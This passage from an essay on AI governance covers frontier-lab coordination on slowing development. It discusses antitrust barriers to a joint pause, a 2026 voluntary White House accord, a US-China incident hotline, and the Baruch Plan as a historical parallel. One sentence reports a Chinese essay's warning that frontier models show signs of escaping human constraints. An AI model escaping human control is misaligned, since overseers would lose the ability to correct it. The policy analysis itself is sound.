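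The exchange may be useful even without a limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who hoped that other companies would publish their losses too, and Mowshowitz called on Google to do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms restrain each other more easily when they can see a rival speeding up. Two companies that regularly published comparable losses would each see at least part of the other's speedup.

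### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors who agree to stop improving their products may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat the worst kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists forms of cooperation that might make AI safer, such as testing each other's models, reporting near-misses and sharing computing power. A joint pause is the most difficult legally, because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust violation.

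Legal uncertainty alone can deter cautious companies from cooperating. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, but only models they had already released. Felstead thinks they may have avoided unreleased ones for fear of the regulators. He also applies the law to OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it in some circumstances. A company can decide by itself to stop competing, but it needs a rival's consent to assist that rival, and this turns a lawful decision into an agreement a court might forbid.

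He suggests four remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already puts joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, where antitrust law normally triples it. The act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would allow them if they addressed a specific danger, had a time limit and were open to review.
- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about AI dangers, as it did for cyber threats in 2015.
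- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could restore the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add protection for safety research.
- Companies could ask the Justice Department for an opinion on a particular plan before carrying it out.

Only the amendment would clearly cover a pause. The new guidelines would be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw them again.

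Antitrust scrutiny of agreements to pause is reasonable. Three companies that agreed not to train bigger models would save billions of dollars and could keep charging for their old ones, which is what a cartel would want. An exemption should therefore require the companies to show what safety work they funded with the savings.

Companies can avoid the legal problem by each adopting a limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea. But then a company that crosses its limit breaks no agreement. A statute would solve both problems, since companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring with each other. American courts also let competitors lobby together for a law, even one that reduces competition between them. So the legal problem gives Amodei another reason to ask for legislation, and OpenAI and Google could join him.

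### The White House accord

The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 on "super intelligence", the term he used to replace "artificial intelligence" in an executive order the same day. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight.

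The accord is the first arrangement about audits to cover all the leading American developers. It is weak on the other conditions. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) notes that it creates no binding rules, so a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment. It also does nothing to slow anyone down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

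Still, the accord could lead to firmer commitments. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force, and officials have since set the 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors. The signatories also agreed to develop common safety standards, and Mowshowitz records that Altman cited that promise when he backed Pachocki's proposal. The accord therefore gives companies a forum to discuss, with the government present, limits that they might be afraid to discuss alone.

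### Talking to China

Even if American companies agreed on everything, they would still have to worry about China. In September 2026, the month of a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomes. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese banks, the US government could use the hotline to say that nobody had ordered the attack. That would reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it would not limit either country's AI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

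Chinese officials have begun to describe the danger in stronger terms. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Amodei and Altman give similar warnings.

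A country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leader to slow down, so a Chinese call for a slowdown proves little about what China would do if it caught up. Beijing can doubt American proposals for similar reasons. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls on chips, and Beijing may see that as a proposal to make the American lead permanent.

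#### The Baruch Plan

The United States made a similar offer in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of violators. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

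Many of the Americans who drafted the Baruch Plan sincerely wanted to prevent an arms race, but Soviet leaders cared more about the order of its steps than about American intentions. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme at the start, while the Americans kept their bombs until the last stage. The Americans would still have known how to make more after that. Most of the countries voting on punishments were friendly to the United States. On 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, the US Navy went ahead with a nuclear test at Bikini Atoll.

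The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy the bombs and then discuss inspection. Under his proposal, the Americans would have given up their advantage with no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Neither side accepted the other's order, and the talks failed. Baruch's plan made refusal easy to justify, but Stalin had already begun a crash programme in 1945 and might have rejected any plan, however fair.

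A speed limit on AI would have the same weakness as Baruch's plan. If the United States and China both developed AI at half speed, a Chinese lag of seven months would become fourteen, and Chinese inspectors would be asked to trust figures from American companies while the American government restricted China's access to chips. Beijing would probably want those restrictions relaxed in return. China would be more likely to accept a cap on capabilities set slightly above the best American models, because Chinese developers could catch up while the Americans waited. Congress would probably object to such a cap because it would let China catch up.
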